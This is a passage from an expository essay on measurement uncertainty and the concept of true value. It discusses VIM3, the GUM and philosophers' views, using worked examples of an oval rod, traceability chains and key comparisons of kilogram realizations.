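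The last note covers most everyday measurement. When the definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other components, JCGM lets people regard the measurand as having an "essentially unique" true value, as the GUM does. In the table for the rod, the definition adds only 0.3 micrometres to the combined uncertainty of the 50-micrometre instrument, so talk of "the" diameter does no harm. With the 0.5-micrometre instrument, such talk is badly misleading. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, even people who use the traditional language of errors can then no longer speak of "the true value" or "the systematic error". The rod is the same in both cases, so "essentially unique" means only that a particular user can safely treat the rod as having one diameter.

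### What VIM3 did not decide

The introduction to VIM3, also published as ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), says that the document gives no preference to any of the approaches. It also says that VIM3 keeps both the concept of true value and the term, because the term is in common use and the concept is important. All eight member organisations of the JCGM approved this text, yet people sometimes cite it as the document in which metrology gave up true values, or at least the idea that each quantity has a single one.

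The misreading is easy to understand, because the same introduction describes a "change" in the treatment of uncertainty from an Error Approach to an Uncertainty Approach, which sounds like progress. It also gives the two approaches different objectives. In the Error Approach, the experimenter tries to get as close as possible to the single true value, while in the Uncertainty Approach, the experimenter assigns an interval of reasonable values. Even the most refined measurement cannot shrink this interval to a point, because the definition of the quantity has only finite detail.

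Ehrlich and colleagues' account of the drafting is less tidy than note 1 of the entry. They say it isn't clear which approach the idea of several true values belongs to, and they treat it as a difficulty for both. They also point out that "true value approach", another name for the Error Approach, is a misnomer, because people who follow the GUM also use the concept of a true value. The GUM is the main document of the Uncertainty Approach, yet it was written for measurands with an essentially unique value. So accepting the GUM's methods doesn't commit someone to the view that quantities have many true values.

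The drafters kept the traditional terms in the body of the vocabulary, rather than in an annex, because many people still use them and they work well enough for many simple measurements. In those cases, people can probably correct every systematic error that matters and take enough readings to deal with the scatter.

VIM3's drafters also had to satisfy the IEC, whose own standard on the performance of measuring equipment avoids the concept of true value. Ehrlich and colleagues show how they did this, definition by definition. For example, the drafters defined definitional uncertainty by referring only to the finite detail in the measurand's definition, rather than to the estimated dispersion of a quantity's true values, so that someone who does not believe in true values can use the term. VIM3 is therefore a compromise, and it is weak evidence for any view about whether true values exist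 or how many there are.

Luca Mari, who sat on the same working group, thinks the introduction makes the two approaches look more opposed than they are. *On the Relations Between Error and Uncertainty in Measurement* (Mari, 2012) argues that anyone who calibrates an instrument relies on reference objects whose values people have deliberately assigned. Mari calls these values "operatively true" and thinks error relative to them is a legitimate part of an uncertainty calculation.

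### Many truths, or many quantities?

Mari also notices a logical difficulty with the idea of a set of true values. If 10.00 mm and 10.02 mm are both true values of the diameter, then the diameter seems both to be 10.00 mm and not to be 10.00 mm. Some people will find this a good reason to reject the idea.

In *True value and uncertainty in measurement*, Raghu Kacker of NIST (2018) argues that every "ordinary" measurand has a range of true values. Kacker calls a measurand ordinary if it is specified by a description, as most measurands of interest in metrology are. The range exists because the description is necessarily incomplete, since it lists only the conditions that affect the quantity significantly.

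Alternatively, the rod has many diameters, one for each direction, and each has one true value. The contradiction then disappears, because 10.00 mm and 10.02 mm are values of different quantities. Robin Willink develops this view in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability*. Willink imagines a rod standing on its flat end, with a rough upper face. Somebody lowers a probe onto $n$ randomly chosen points of that face, records each height exactly, and takes the average, $\bar z$. Willink denies that $\bar z$ estimates "the length of the rod", since the rod has no unique length, and asks what it does estimate.

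It could be an estimate of the mean length $\mu$ over the whole face. If the heights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard uncertainty is then $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Or a client may need the length $z_0$ at one particular point, which nobody has identified yet. The best estimate is still $\bar z$, but its error is now

$$\bar z - z_0 = (\bar z - \mu) + (\mu - z_0).$$

The two parts have variances $\sigma^2/n$ and $\sigma^2$, so the standard uncertainty is

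$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}},$$

which is $\sqrt{n+1}$ times larger. The readings and the estimate are identical in both cases, and only the measurand differs.

Suppose the machinist measures the oval rod in ten random directions with a perfect instrument, and $\sigma$ is the 5.8 micrometres found earlier. The standard uncertainty is 1.8 micrometres for the mean diameter and 6.1 for the diameter in a direction that the customer has not yet revealed. With a thousand directions, these fall to 0.2 and 5.8. More readings bring the uncertainty of the mean ever closer to zero, but the uncertainty for the unrevealed direction settles at 5.8 micrometres, which is the definitional uncertainty.

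Willink's view gives definitional uncertainty a clearer meaning than it has in VIM3. The standard deviation the machinist put on the room's temperature expressed ignorance of a fact. But a machinist who knew the rod's diameter exactly in every direction would still have to report an uncertainty of 5.8 micrometres to a customer who asked for "the diameter". For Willink, this remaining uncertainty is about which of the rod's diameters the customer will need, and it makes sense to attach a probability to that.

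If the customer has no direction in mind and never will, Willink's answer is to choose a target value. The target can be the midpoint if the values consistent with the definition form an interval, or the median if they form a distribution. There is then one unknown number to estimate, so the dispute about true values can be set aside. But the customer did not ask for the midpoint. Kacker's description seems more faithful to a vague request, since a range of answers satisfies such a request. Willink's approach is better for anyone who has to act on the result, because it requires somebody to decide what the number is for.

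Willink's approach also assumes that a specification can be completed, so that "the length at this point" picks out exactly one quantity. The philosopher Paul Teller argues that it can't. His example in *Measurement Accuracy Realism* is the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House at eight o'clock on a certain evening. This description doesn't settle whether the vestibule counts as part of the building, whether the doors are open, or whether there is an audience. Even in the empty auditorium, the temperature varies from place to place, and the speed of sound varies with it. Adding more detail to the description would still leave some question of this kind open.

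One example in the GUM is the speed of sound in dry air of a stated composition, at 273.15 K and a stated pressure. Teller thinks there are two ways to read the temperature, and both fail. If it means 273.15 K give or take 0.005 K, a range of speeds fits the description, extending about 3 millimetres per second either way in a speed of about 331 metres per second. If it means exactly 273.15 K throughout, the description fits no real air, because the temperature of real air always varies slightly from place to place.

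Teller doesn't deny that there may be exact quantities in nature, but claims that expressions such as "the temperature of the water in this glass" fail to pick out any one of them. Kacker finds many true values and Willink finds many quantities, but Teller thinks that, strictly speaking, the expression has no referent. Teller doesn't think giving an interval helps, because people who give one normally mean that the true value lies somewhere inside it, which brings back the exact value they were trying to avoid. That objection is effective against an interval that expresses ignorance. It seems weaker against the rod's range of 10.00 to 10.02 mm, which covers the results of measuring in different directions and contains no single favoured diameter. Teller could correctly reply that the ends of the range are not exact either, but the remaining disagreement would be over nanometres.

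Teller's argument casts doubt on the exception for fundamental constants. Physicists identify a quantity such as mass by its role in a theory, and Teller points out that mass is rather different in Newton's mechanics, in relativity and in quantum field theory. If so, "the mass of the electron" is a complete description only relative to a theory, and present theories are idealised. JCGM's exception is then as secure as the physics behind it, which is enough for most purposes but does not guarantee that the phrase refers to exactly one thing.

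The philosopher Bas van Fraassen accepts much of this criticism. He offers a different account in *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, where a quantity term refers to an element of a theoretical model. In his view, the model's connection with real objects lies in whether different measurement procedures give results that agree, which people can check at any level of precision.

This explains fairly well where the rod's single true value comes from. If a machinist models the rod as a perfect cylinder, the model has exactly one diameter. Readings taken in different directions with the 50-micrometre instrument agree well enough to be consistent with that model. With the 0.5-micrometre instrument, they disagree by up to 20 micrometres, so the machinist has to replace the cylinder with an oval. An oval has a largest diameter and a mean diameter, each with one value, but no single quantity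 that is "the diameter".

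## Can uncertainty be quantified without assuming a true value?

The machinist calculated an uncertainty of 7.2 micrometres for the second steel bar without using a true value. A critic can reply that the calculation still assumed one, because the readings, the certificate and the thermostat matter only as reasons why the result might differ from the bar's actual length. In Annex E of the GUM, JCGM addresses this objection by deriving the law of propagation of uncertainty twice, once without true values and once with them.

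### One formula from two starting points

In the derivation without true values, each input $w_i$ has a distribution of values that the machinist could reasonably attribute to it, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Squaring and averaging the straight-line approximation for the result $z$,

$$z-\mu_z = \sum_i c_i\,(w_i-\mu_i),$$

gives the law in its earlier form for uncorrelated inputs, with the same coefficients $c_i$:

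$$\sigma_z^2 = \sum_i c_i^2\,\sigma_i^2 .$$

In the other derivation, $\mu_i$ is the one true value of the $i$-th quantity, which nobody knows, and the estimate is $w_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is its error. The errors are zero on average. The straight-line approximation becomes $\varepsilon_z = \sum c_i\,\varepsilon_i$, and squaring and averaging gives the same formula, with $\sigma_i$ now the standard deviation of an error. For the machinist's bar,

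$$\varepsilon_Y = \varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_C - K\varepsilon_T,$$

and the variances 3.6, 4.0 and 44.1 add up to 51.7, as they did before.

The results have to agree because an error is an estimate minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every value shifts a distribution without changing its width.

But the second derivation requires errors to average zero, and under the frequency interpretation of probability they often don't. In the room that stays at 20.6 °C, for example, the temperature error is −0.6 °C every time. If the correction on the certificate is exact, the only spread is the 1.9 micrometres from the readings. An interval extending twice that far on either side of the result would contain the bar's length at 20 °C only about 5% of the time, because the results are on average about 7 micrometres too long.

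JCGM addresses this in a note saying that the comparison assumes probability is a degree of belief. Without that assumption, the comparison holds only if every uncertainty comes from a Type A evaluation. As a statement of belief, an average error of zero means that the machinist has no more reason to think the room too warm than too cold. This also answers Pavese's complaint that the GUM contradicts itself by assuming an expected error of zero after correction while admitting that a small uncertainty doesn't guarantee a small error. A person can have no reason to expect an error in one direction more than the other and still admit that the error may be large.

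### What the agreement proves

JCGM concludes that the GUM's approach makes "any mention of error entirely unnecessary". In *Truth and uncertainty* (*Atmospheric Measurement Techniques*, 2022), von Clarmann, Compernolle and Hase argue that error and uncertainty are the same concept. They found no evidence in the GUM that the two words describe different relations between measured and true values.

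Equal numbers don't establish either conclusion. Different things can be equal in number, like the people and seats in a full cinema. The numbers would also agree even if one of the two accounts were badly confused, because the accounts differ only by a constant.

The agreement does show that once the model and its inputs are written down, nobody has to choose between the accounts to do the arithmetic. But the machinist included the room temperature in the model because a warm bar is longer than the same bar at 20 °C, so an uncorrected reading would be wrong. JCGM reasons the same way in Annex D, where it lists imperfect calibration and imperfect knowledge of the temperature as contributions to an unknown error. People can therefore stop mentioning error only after they have used the idea to decide what goes into the calculation.

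The claim that the concepts are identical is partly a matter of wording. Antonio Possolo of NIST refereed the paper for the journal, and his report, Possolo (2021), *Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads*, separates two things that people call "error". In the equation $m = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $m$ is a measured mass and $\mu$ the true one, the error is $\varepsilon$, a single unknown number. A standard deviation summarizes how large $\varepsilon$ is likely to be. The machinist's 7.2 micrometres can't be the error itself, which might be 1 micrometre or 20, but it can be an estimate of the error's likely size. Von Clarmann and colleagues seem to use "error" in this second sense.

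Possolo agrees with their main conclusion but finds them too polemical. He points out that JCGM calls its definition "not inconsistent" with the older idea of uncertainty as a measure of possible error, and he counts 131 uses of the word "error" in the GUM. He calls errors the "carriers" of uncertainty, comparing them to photons, which physicists describe as the carriers of light waves. The comparison is compatible with both views, but it leaves open whether uncertainty can be described without referring to errors.

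### Is an unknowable value any use?

JCGM says it avoids true value and error because both are unknowable. *Error or Uncertainty?*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's (KIT) summary of its 2022 paper, replies much as Bich does that a definition can refer to a value nobody knows. This refutes the argument from unknowability, but it does not show whether people who calculate uncertainties need the concept of a true value.

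Another argument in the KIT summary comes closer to showing a need. A bar's length affects the reading, and the machinist has to reason backwards from the reading to the length. Bayes' theorem is the rule for doing this when the link is one of probability:

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Here $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the reading $x$ if the length is $\theta$, and $p(\theta)$ describes what the machinist knew about the length beforehand. Suppose a factory's bars average 1000.000 mm with a standard deviation of 5 micrometres, and an instrument has random errors with the same standard deviation. Both distributions are normal, and the instrument reads 1000.010 mm for one of the bars. Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of 1000.005 mm with a standard uncertainty of 3.5 micrometres. Someone who ignores the factory's average and centres the distribution on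 the reading will instead report 1000.010 mm with a standard uncertainty of 5 micrometres. The Bayesian estimate is lower because a bar 5 micrometres too long and an error of 5 micrometres are a more likely combination than a bar 10 micrometres too long and no error.

The calculation depends on how probable each reading would be if the bar had a given length, so it treats the bar as having one. But $\theta$ may be only a parameter in somebody's model of the bar. The argument shows that the model needs a definite length, not that the bar has one. JCGM doesn't use Bayes' theorem in the GUM, and Possolo notes that the word "Bayesian" occurs there only once, in the title of a reference.

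Possolo also cites the practice of NIST, which sells reference materials (samples whose properties it has measured and certified) and states that each certified value is an estimate of the true value of a defined measurand. He thinks this conflicts with JCGM's claim to have uncoupled uncertainty from true value. The statement is good evidence of how NIST thinks, but NIST could probably reword it without changing any certificate.

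He also claims that people can sometimes estimate the error itself, including its sign, but the jackknife can do this only for the average error that comes from the formula. The jackknife is a statistical method that leaves out each reading in turn to see how the estimate changes. Suppose someone measures the side of a square plate $n$ times and squares the mean to get the area. The result is too large on average by the variance of the readings divided by $n$, and the jackknife can detect this from the readings alone. It can't detect the error caused by the room being at 20.6 °C, because the temperature affects every reading in the same way.

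### What Bridgman's argument supports

Critics of true value often appeal to Bridgman's doctrine that operations define concepts. Einstein had asked what operations would establish that two events are simultaneous, and found that the answer depends on the observer's motion. Bridgman analyzed length the same way. Bich accepts from this analysis that even laying a rod against an object requires a model of what might affect the comparison, but he rejects the conclusion others draw from it, that a quantity has no true value.

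Bich thinks the critics apply Bridgman's doctrine selectively. It holds that different ways of measuring strictly measure different things. If so, two laboratories that use different methods can't contradict each other, because they are reporting on different quantities. That applies to the mass of the electron as much as to the length of a rod, so a consistent follower of Bridgman would not exempt fundamental constants the way VIM3 does. Bich instead treats every measurand as if it were a fundamental constant. If a measurand is too loosely defined for that, he looks for a better-defined one.

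This works against a strict operationalist, but it is weaker against someone who declines to talk about true values yet still expects different methods to agree.

Bich's more general argument is that estimation theory, from which metrologists take their methods, depends entirely on the idealised concepts of true value and error, and that he knows of no working operational replacement. Gauss's mean squared error, for instance, is the average of $(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$, which makes no sense without $\theta$. An alternative is to judge a procedure by how well it predicts further readings, provided they come from other instruments in other rooms. A reading from the same instrument in the same warm room would share the same 7 micrometre offset, so a biased procedure would score well. Nothing rules out a theory built on predictions across instruments and rooms, so Bich's argument challenges the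 operational side but does not refute it.

Bich also asks what the standard deviation is of. It must belong to a distribution, but JCGM's definition of standard uncertainty doesn't specify which one. The machinist reports only one length, so the "values that could reasonably be attributed" to the bar are possible values, and it is normally reasonable to attribute a length to a bar if the bar might have that length.

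### What could make a 95% interval wrong?

Suppose a laboratory reports a 95% probability that a bar's length is within 14 micrometres of a stated figure. A defender of true value can ask what would make this statement wrong, other than the bar's length being outside that interval.

A length outside the interval would not by itself show that the laboratory misjudged its uncertainty, because a correctly stated 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. Out of a hundred such intervals, about five should miss. If the misses are independent, twelve or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such batches, so a laboratory with twelve misses is probably understating its uncertainties. *On the meaning of uncertainty of measurement* (Grégis, 2022) explains that under the frequency interpretation of confidence intervals, each interval either contains the true value or doesn't,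 and the 95% is the expected long-run success rate.

Some common rules fail this test even without any systematic error. If a laboratory takes three normally distributed readings and reports their mean, plus or minus twice $s/\sqrt{3}$, the interval contains the true value only 82% of the time. With ten readings, the corresponding figure is 92%. *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements* uses simulations to test rules for instruments that round their readings. The simulations generate many readings from a chosen true value, which is therefore known, and count how often the error falls within the stated uncertainty.

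A workshop has no reference value for a customer's bar, but the machinist can measure a certified bar on many different days and count how many of the uncertainty intervals contain the certified length. The certified length must have a much smaller uncertainty than the intervals being tested, but it doesn't have to be exactly true.

Past measurements of the physical constants provide a version of this test. Grégis quotes a 1986 paper by Henrion and Fischhoff, which found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. Its "surprise index" is the percentage of 98% intervals that miss the true value, so it should be about 2. But anyone who computes it has to substitute a later, presumably better value for the true one.

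Grégis also describes how Raymond Birge combined six ways of finding Planck's constant in 1929. The results agreed at around $6.55\times10^{-34}$ joule-seconds, but today's value is $6.626\times10^{-34}$, more than 1% higher. So people must have meant more by getting the constant right than agreement between the six methods.

JCGM answers the original question without mentioning truth. In Annex D, it says that a result's uncertainty is an estimate of how near the result is to "the best value that is consistent with presently available knowledge", and not necessarily an indication of how near it is to the value of the measurand. On this view, an uncertainty is wrong if it misrepresents the evidence. A machinist who ignored a thermometer on the wall would have reported the wrong interval even if the bar's length happened to fall inside it. Missing the length would not be a mistake if the machinist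 had used all the evidence well.

That distinction is sound, and defenders of true value need it too, since they must also allow that a carefully derived interval can miss. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with a field whose members each use their evidence carefully and whose 98% intervals miss far more than 2% of the time. Describing that failure requires comparing the intervals with something outside them. The operational side can use later results for this without calling them true, but it then has to explain why later results should correct earlier ones rather than the reverse. Someone who believes in a true value can say that later results are probably closer to it.

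### Kacker's objection to coverage intervals

*Removing divergence of JCGM documents from the GUM (1993)* (Kacker, 2016) objects that the JCGM has gone back to true values. It argues that the GUM's great contribution was to disconnect uncertainty from true value and error, and that the supplements reconnected them by defining a coverage interval as one that contains the true value with a stated probability. JCGM 101, the 2008 supplement that introduced the simulation method, reports such an interval. Kacker wants the JCGM either to remove the divergence from the GUM or to stop calling these documents supplements to it.

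He is right about the change. *Coverage Intervals* quotes the GUM's original aim, which was an interval that covers a large fraction of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity. A person can check by calculation whether an interval does this, because the claim is about the distribution, whereas the claim that the interval probably contains the true value is about the bar. The reference to truth is also deliberate. Replies to comments on a draft, published by the BIPM, defend the term "true value" partly because another supplement uses it to define a coverage interval.

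Kacker (2018), in *Measurement uncertainty and its connection with true value in the GUM*, adds that a coverage interval requires a unique true value. He thinks such intervals are of little use because most measurands have a range of true values. This objection is too strong, because JCGM's VIM3 defines a coverage interval as one that contains the *set* of true values with a stated probability, a definition that makes sense for a quantity with many true values.

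For the rod with diameters from 10.00 to 10.02 mm, the wording changes how wide the interval must be. Suppose a perfect instrument has found those limits. An interval that contains the whole set must be at least 20 micrometres wide, whatever the stated probability. An interval for the diameter in a direction the customer will pick at random can be narrower. If all the values are equally probable, it is 19 micrometres wide at 95% and 10 micrometres wide at 50%. Both kinds of interval are meaningful, and the issuer of a certificate has to state which kind it gives. A coverage probability requires a definite event, such as "the interval contains the diameter in the chosen direction", and a unique true value is only one way to define such an event.

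Kacker's remaining complaint is that an evaluated coverage probability is never strictly correct. That is fair, because the probability depends on the distributions assumed for the inputs. But the standard uncertainty depends on them too, as the machinist found by replacing the rectangular distribution for temperature with a triangular one. The complaint is therefore no reason to prefer either the coverage probability or the standard uncertainty.

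The operational view has more trouble explaining why a customer should care about the result. Suppose the customer has a slot 20 micrometres longer than the reported length of the bar, and the laboratory says that almost none of the values it could reasonably attribute to the bar exceed the length of the slot. This is reassuring only if it bears on whether the bar will fit. An operationalist can say that it does, because the distribution expresses how confident the customer should be that the bar will fit. A bar that jams would then count against the report, and anyone can see that happen without knowing the bar's true length.

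This is probably the operational side's best reply, because it replaces the true value with events that people can observe. But to get from a distribution of lengths to the chance of a jam, the customer has to reason that the bar will fit if it is shorter than the slot, and that reasoning assumes the bar has a length.

People can treat uncertainty as a state of information without giving up true values. Grégis quotes Bich, one of the firmest defenders of true value, as saying that "the published uncertainty is my uncertainty". A private degree of belief can still be about the length of a bar. Kacker (2020), in *Operational Measurement Uncertainty and Bayesian Probability Distribution*, argues conversely that the JCGM could make its documents consistent with Bayesian thinking and still keep the operational view. The dispute over whether uncertainty is a state of information is therefore largely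 separate from the dispute over true values.

### Truth inside a model

Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, trace the debate to two attitudes towards quantities. A realist thinks a table has a definite length whether or not anyone measures it, and attributes scatter in the readings to error. An instrumentalist thinks people introduce numbers when they set up a measurement procedure, and treats the scatter as a sign of uncertainty that no procedure can completely remove. Mari and Giordani think both attitudes leave out the model people use to describe the object.

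Mari and Giordani use the example of the area of a sheet of paper. People usually treat the sheet as a rectangle, measure two sides and multiply. The rectangle in the model has exactly one true area, the product of its sides. The real sheet isn't quite a rectangle. Suppose it is 297 mm long, 210.0 mm wide at the top and 210.4 mm wide at the bottom, with straight edges. Someone who multiplies the length by the top width gets 62,370 square millimetres, but the sheet's area is about 59 square millimetres larger. The sides were measured and multiplied correctly, so the difference comes from treating the sheet as a rectangle. In their view, truth belongs to statements about the rectangle, and uncertainty includes doubt about how well the rectangle represents the sheet.

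This explains how people can talk sensibly about "the" area of something with ragged edges, but it doesn't remove the comparison with the real sheet. A realist will say that the 59 square millimetres are the difference between the model's area and the sheet's actual area. An instrumentalist can say that they are the difference between the model's area and the area in a better model, with four unequal sides instead of a rectangle. The paper is the same size whichever of them is right, so at this stage the dispute is about words.

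Mari and Giordani's account of instruments is more practical. They distinguish three activities that use an instrument in the same way but start from different information. A spring that stretches when someone hangs a weight on it illustrates the difference.

| Activity | What people know at the start | What they want to find |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Reference forces and the lengths they produce | The relation between force and length |
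| Measurement | That relation and one length | An unknown force |
| Characterisation | A reference force and the calibrated spring's results for it | How far the results scatter, and how far their average is from the reference |

If reference forces of 1 and 2 newtons stretch the spring by 20 and 40 mm, the user can infer that an unknown force that stretches it by 30 mm is 1.5 newtons. This inference is a measurement, but it doesn't reveal an error. To find an error, somebody has to apply a known force, such as a 1.5-newton standard. If the calibrated spring gives 1.52 newtons on average, the error is 0.02 newtons.

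The standard's value is what Mari calls operatively true. Mari and Giordani conclude that accuracy is a property of instruments, that uncertainty is a property of results, and that metrologists need both. This seems right as a description of laboratories.

The account is weaker for the object the customer wants measured. The error found with the standard carries over to an unknown force only if the spring behaves the same way both times, which Mari and Giordani recognise as an assumption. Some subjects also have no equivalent of a reference force. For example, a ministry that wants to test its mathematics exam has no student with a certified level of understanding to test it on.

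They are also a little unfair to the GUM. They find it odd that the true value can be dropped because it is unknowable and yet be identical with the best estimate, which people know. But JCGM identifies the true value with *the value of the measurand*, not with the estimate, and says in Annex D that nobody can know that value exactly.

The philosopher Eran Tal also puts models at the centre. Venner (2022) reports in *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* that Tal's account starts from the difference between an instrument's indications and the outcome of a measurement. The number on the machinist's instrument is an indication. The outcome is a claim about the bar at 20 °C, which the machinist can reach only by making assumptions about steel, temperature and the instrument. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, credits Tal with showing that listing and adding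 up the sources of uncertainty also involves working on a model.

Tal's work on timekeeping gives the clearest example of a reference that doesn't approximate anything. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time, is calculated from a weighted average of clocks, with further corrections and an occasional leap second. *Caesium Seconds* (2020) quotes Tal's view that UTC is not an estimate of a parameter that exists independently of people's minds. A clock can be 3 microseconds fast against UTC even if there is no "real time" for UTC to match.

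The example is convincing for the time of day, which people settle by agreement, but less convincing for the length of a second. Timekeepers have to "steer" the average towards the second as defined by the caesium atom, so its rate can be wrong. The length of a steel bar is more like the length of a second, because once people had chosen the millimetre, they couldn't also choose how many millimetres long the bar would be.

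### A target for corrections

de Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, think that metrologists who describe results only as states of knowledge have forgotten why anyone corrects a result. People notice a constant error when they measure the same quantity in another way and get a different answer, and they treat the difference as a problem because they expected the answers to agree. The two philosophers therefore keep the true value as a "regulative idea", a goal that directs people's work whether or not they ever reach it. Accuracy then becomes a matter of how reliable the process of correction is, including the criticism that scientists make of one another's results.

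This commits people to less than a belief in true values does. They only have to expect that careful measurements of one quantity will agree after correction, and they can find out that they are wrong. With the oval rod, for example, no correction to the instrument would have made the diameters in different directions agree, so the machinist had to define a more specific quantity. Someone who assumes that the rod has one true diameter might go on looking for a fault in the instrument.

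The idea of a common target for different methods also keeps what was sound in the case for truth, because people who build and check a measurement need something for it to be right or wrong about. The concept of a true value is coherent and useful in a model, but this does not show that every measurand has an exact value in nature.

People who disagree about the purpose of an uncertainty can publish different numbers, despite the agreement in Annex E. Suppose two laboratories report 1000.000 mm and 1000.010 mm for the same well-defined bar, each with a standard uncertainty of 1 micrometre. The usual formula combines these into 1000.005 mm with an uncertainty of 0.7 micrometres. Yet the results are 10 micrometres apart, so at least one laboratory is wrong by 5 micrometres or more. Someone who wants the uncertainty interval to contain the bar's length will widen it, while someone who wants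 the most precise summary of the reported data may leave it alone, or choose one laboratory and discard the other.

Grégis's slides describe a dispute of this sort among the physicists who compile recommended values of the constants. In 1929, Birge chose Albert Michelson's value for the speed of light from among several inconsistent ones. At a conference in 1970, Peter Bender argued that such choices made the published uncertainties systematically too small, because they did not allow for the chance that the compiler had chosen wrongly. Barry Taylor replied that scientists who needed the last decimal places would go back to the original papers, and that everyone else "could use almost any number". He wanted to give the first group the most precise values possible, knowing that those values might mislead them.

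Grégis reads Bender as treating uncertainty as a success rate, and Taylor as caring little about whether a value holds up in the long run. That reading is fair for the individual numbers, but Taylor and his colleagues also defended precise measurements because they can expose unnoticed inconsistencies in physics, which a very wide interval would hide. Bender wanted each published interval to be safe to use, while Taylor was willing to publish some that would fail if their failures helped physicists find mistakes.

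## How do laboratories find mistakes when the truth is unknown?

Taylor was willing to publish values that might turn out wrong because he expected other physicists to catch the mistakes. Laboratories cannot look up the true value, so they compare their results with reference values and with one another's results, and they treat a large enough disagreement as a sign of a mistake.

### The calibration chain

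The machinist's instrument read 1000.005 mm for a bar certified as 1000.000 mm, and the machinist blamed the instrument rather than the bar. That was reasonable because a better-equipped laboratory had measured the bar against its own reference, which a still better laboratory had measured. A result has metrological traceability if an unbroken, documented chain of such calibrations links it to a reference.

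Each link adds uncertainty. Suppose a national laboratory measures a one-metre bar by laser with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 micrometres. A calibration company compares its own bar with that one, which adds 0.2 micrometres, and then compares the workshop's bar with its own, which adds 1. The machinist's own comparison adds 2 more. In quadrature, these come to

$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.2^2+1^2+2^2}\approx 2.2\ \text{micrometres}.$$

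The national laboratory contributes a negligible share of this uncertainty, provided its stated uncertainty is right. But if an unnoticed fault in the laser makes its values 3 micrometres too large, the values for every bar further down the chain will also be 3 micrometres too large. Nobody in the workshop can find the fault by checking against bars higher up the same chain.

The chain ends at the definitions of the International System of Units (SI), which people choose rather than measure. Since 1983 the definition of the metre has fixed the speed of light in a vacuum at 299,792,458 metres per second, which NIST lists as exact. A laboratory still has to build something that puts the definition into practice, which metrologists call a realization. For example, light has a slightly shorter wavelength in air than in a vacuum, and ignoring this would cause an error of about 270 micrometres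 in a metre. The laboratory corrects for this, but the correction is uncertain. Every realization therefore has some uncertainty even though the definition has none, and it can also have a fault that nobody has noticed.

### The compatibility test

Suppose two laboratories measure the diameter of the same rod in the same marked direction. One reports 10.00 mm and the other 10.07 mm, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 mm. By the propagation law, the standard uncertainty of the difference is

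$$u_d=\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2-2r\,u_1u_2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two results. The results are metrologically compatible if they differ by less than $k\,u_d$, where $k$ is a multiple that somebody has chosen beforehand, often 2. If the laboratories worked independently, $r$ is zero and $u_d$ is 0.028 mm. Twice that is 0.057 mm. The results differ by 0.07 mm, so they are incompatible.

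With $k = 3$ the limit would have been 0.085 mm, and the two laboratories would have passed. A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms but misses more mistakes. If errors are normally distributed and every laboratory has stated its uncertainty correctly, a pair of independent results fails at $k = 2$ about 4.6% of the time. Ten laboratories make 45 pairs, so about two pairs should fail even if nobody has made a mistake. A difference as large as the one between these two laboratories would occur by chance in a single pair about 1.3% of the time.

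The test does not show which laboratory is wrong. Both may be, or one may have reported a good value with too small an uncertainty. If a third laboratory reports 10.01 mm, also with an uncertainty of 0.02 mm, its result is compatible with 10.00 mm and narrowly incompatible with 10.07 mm. Most people would then suspect the laboratory that reported 10.07 mm, but they should be less confident if the other two calibrated their instruments with the same bar.

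Laboratories that state larger uncertainties pass more easily, so agreement is impressive only if the stated uncertainties are small. If both of the original laboratories had stated an uncertainty of 0.03 mm, the limit would have been 0.085 mm and the same two diameters would have been compatible.

### Comparing kilograms

National laboratories have no better laboratory to send their standards to, so they test one another in exercises called key comparisons. One example is the kilogram, which until 2019 was the mass of a metal cylinder kept at the BIPM. The definition now fixes the value of the Planck constant, so any laboratory with the right equipment can realize a kilogram itself. One method uses a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. Another finds the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere by adding up the masses of its atoms.

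Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, which ran from September 2024 to December 2025. Six used Kibble balances, one a related device called a joule balance, and three silicon spheres, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March*. Each institute used its own experiment to assign a mass to a one-kilogram standard, and the BIPM weighed the standards against one another. If two institutes' figures imply that their standards differ by 30 micrograms, but the BIPM's balance shows a difference of 10, the institutes disagree by 20 micrograms about how heavy a kilogram is.

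The reference value in such a comparison comes from the participants. BIPM's *Completion of the second key comparison of kilogram realizations* (2023) records that the previous round used the weighted mean of their results. The usual weights are $1/u^2$, so a laboratory that states half the uncertainty gets four times the weight. An overconfident laboratory can therefore pull the reference value toward its own result. If three laboratories report a deviation of 0 with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, and a fourth reports 30 with an uncertainty of 5, the weighted mean is about 25. If the fourth laboratory has overlooked a source of error, the three sound results will look too low.

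The realizations of the kilogram do not yet agree well enough for each country to rely on its own. Since 1 March 2026 laboratories have used an agreed "consensus value", based on the last three comparisons, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. A one-kilogram weight whose certificate traces back to the old metal cylinder is now assigned a mass 12 micrograms lower, and one certified under the previous consensus value a mass 5 micrograms lower, although the weights have not changed. BIPM says the arrangement will last until the spread of the realizations is compatible with their stated uncertainties. A purely conventional value would need no uncertainty, so the people who adopted this one evidently regard it as an estimate that could be wrong.

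### When the results share a standard

*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) repeats a story that metrologists like to tell about Zanzibar. A retired sea captain fires a gun every day when his watch shows noon, and he sets the watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets the clock by the captain's gun. The watch and the clock agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the gun goes off at noon.

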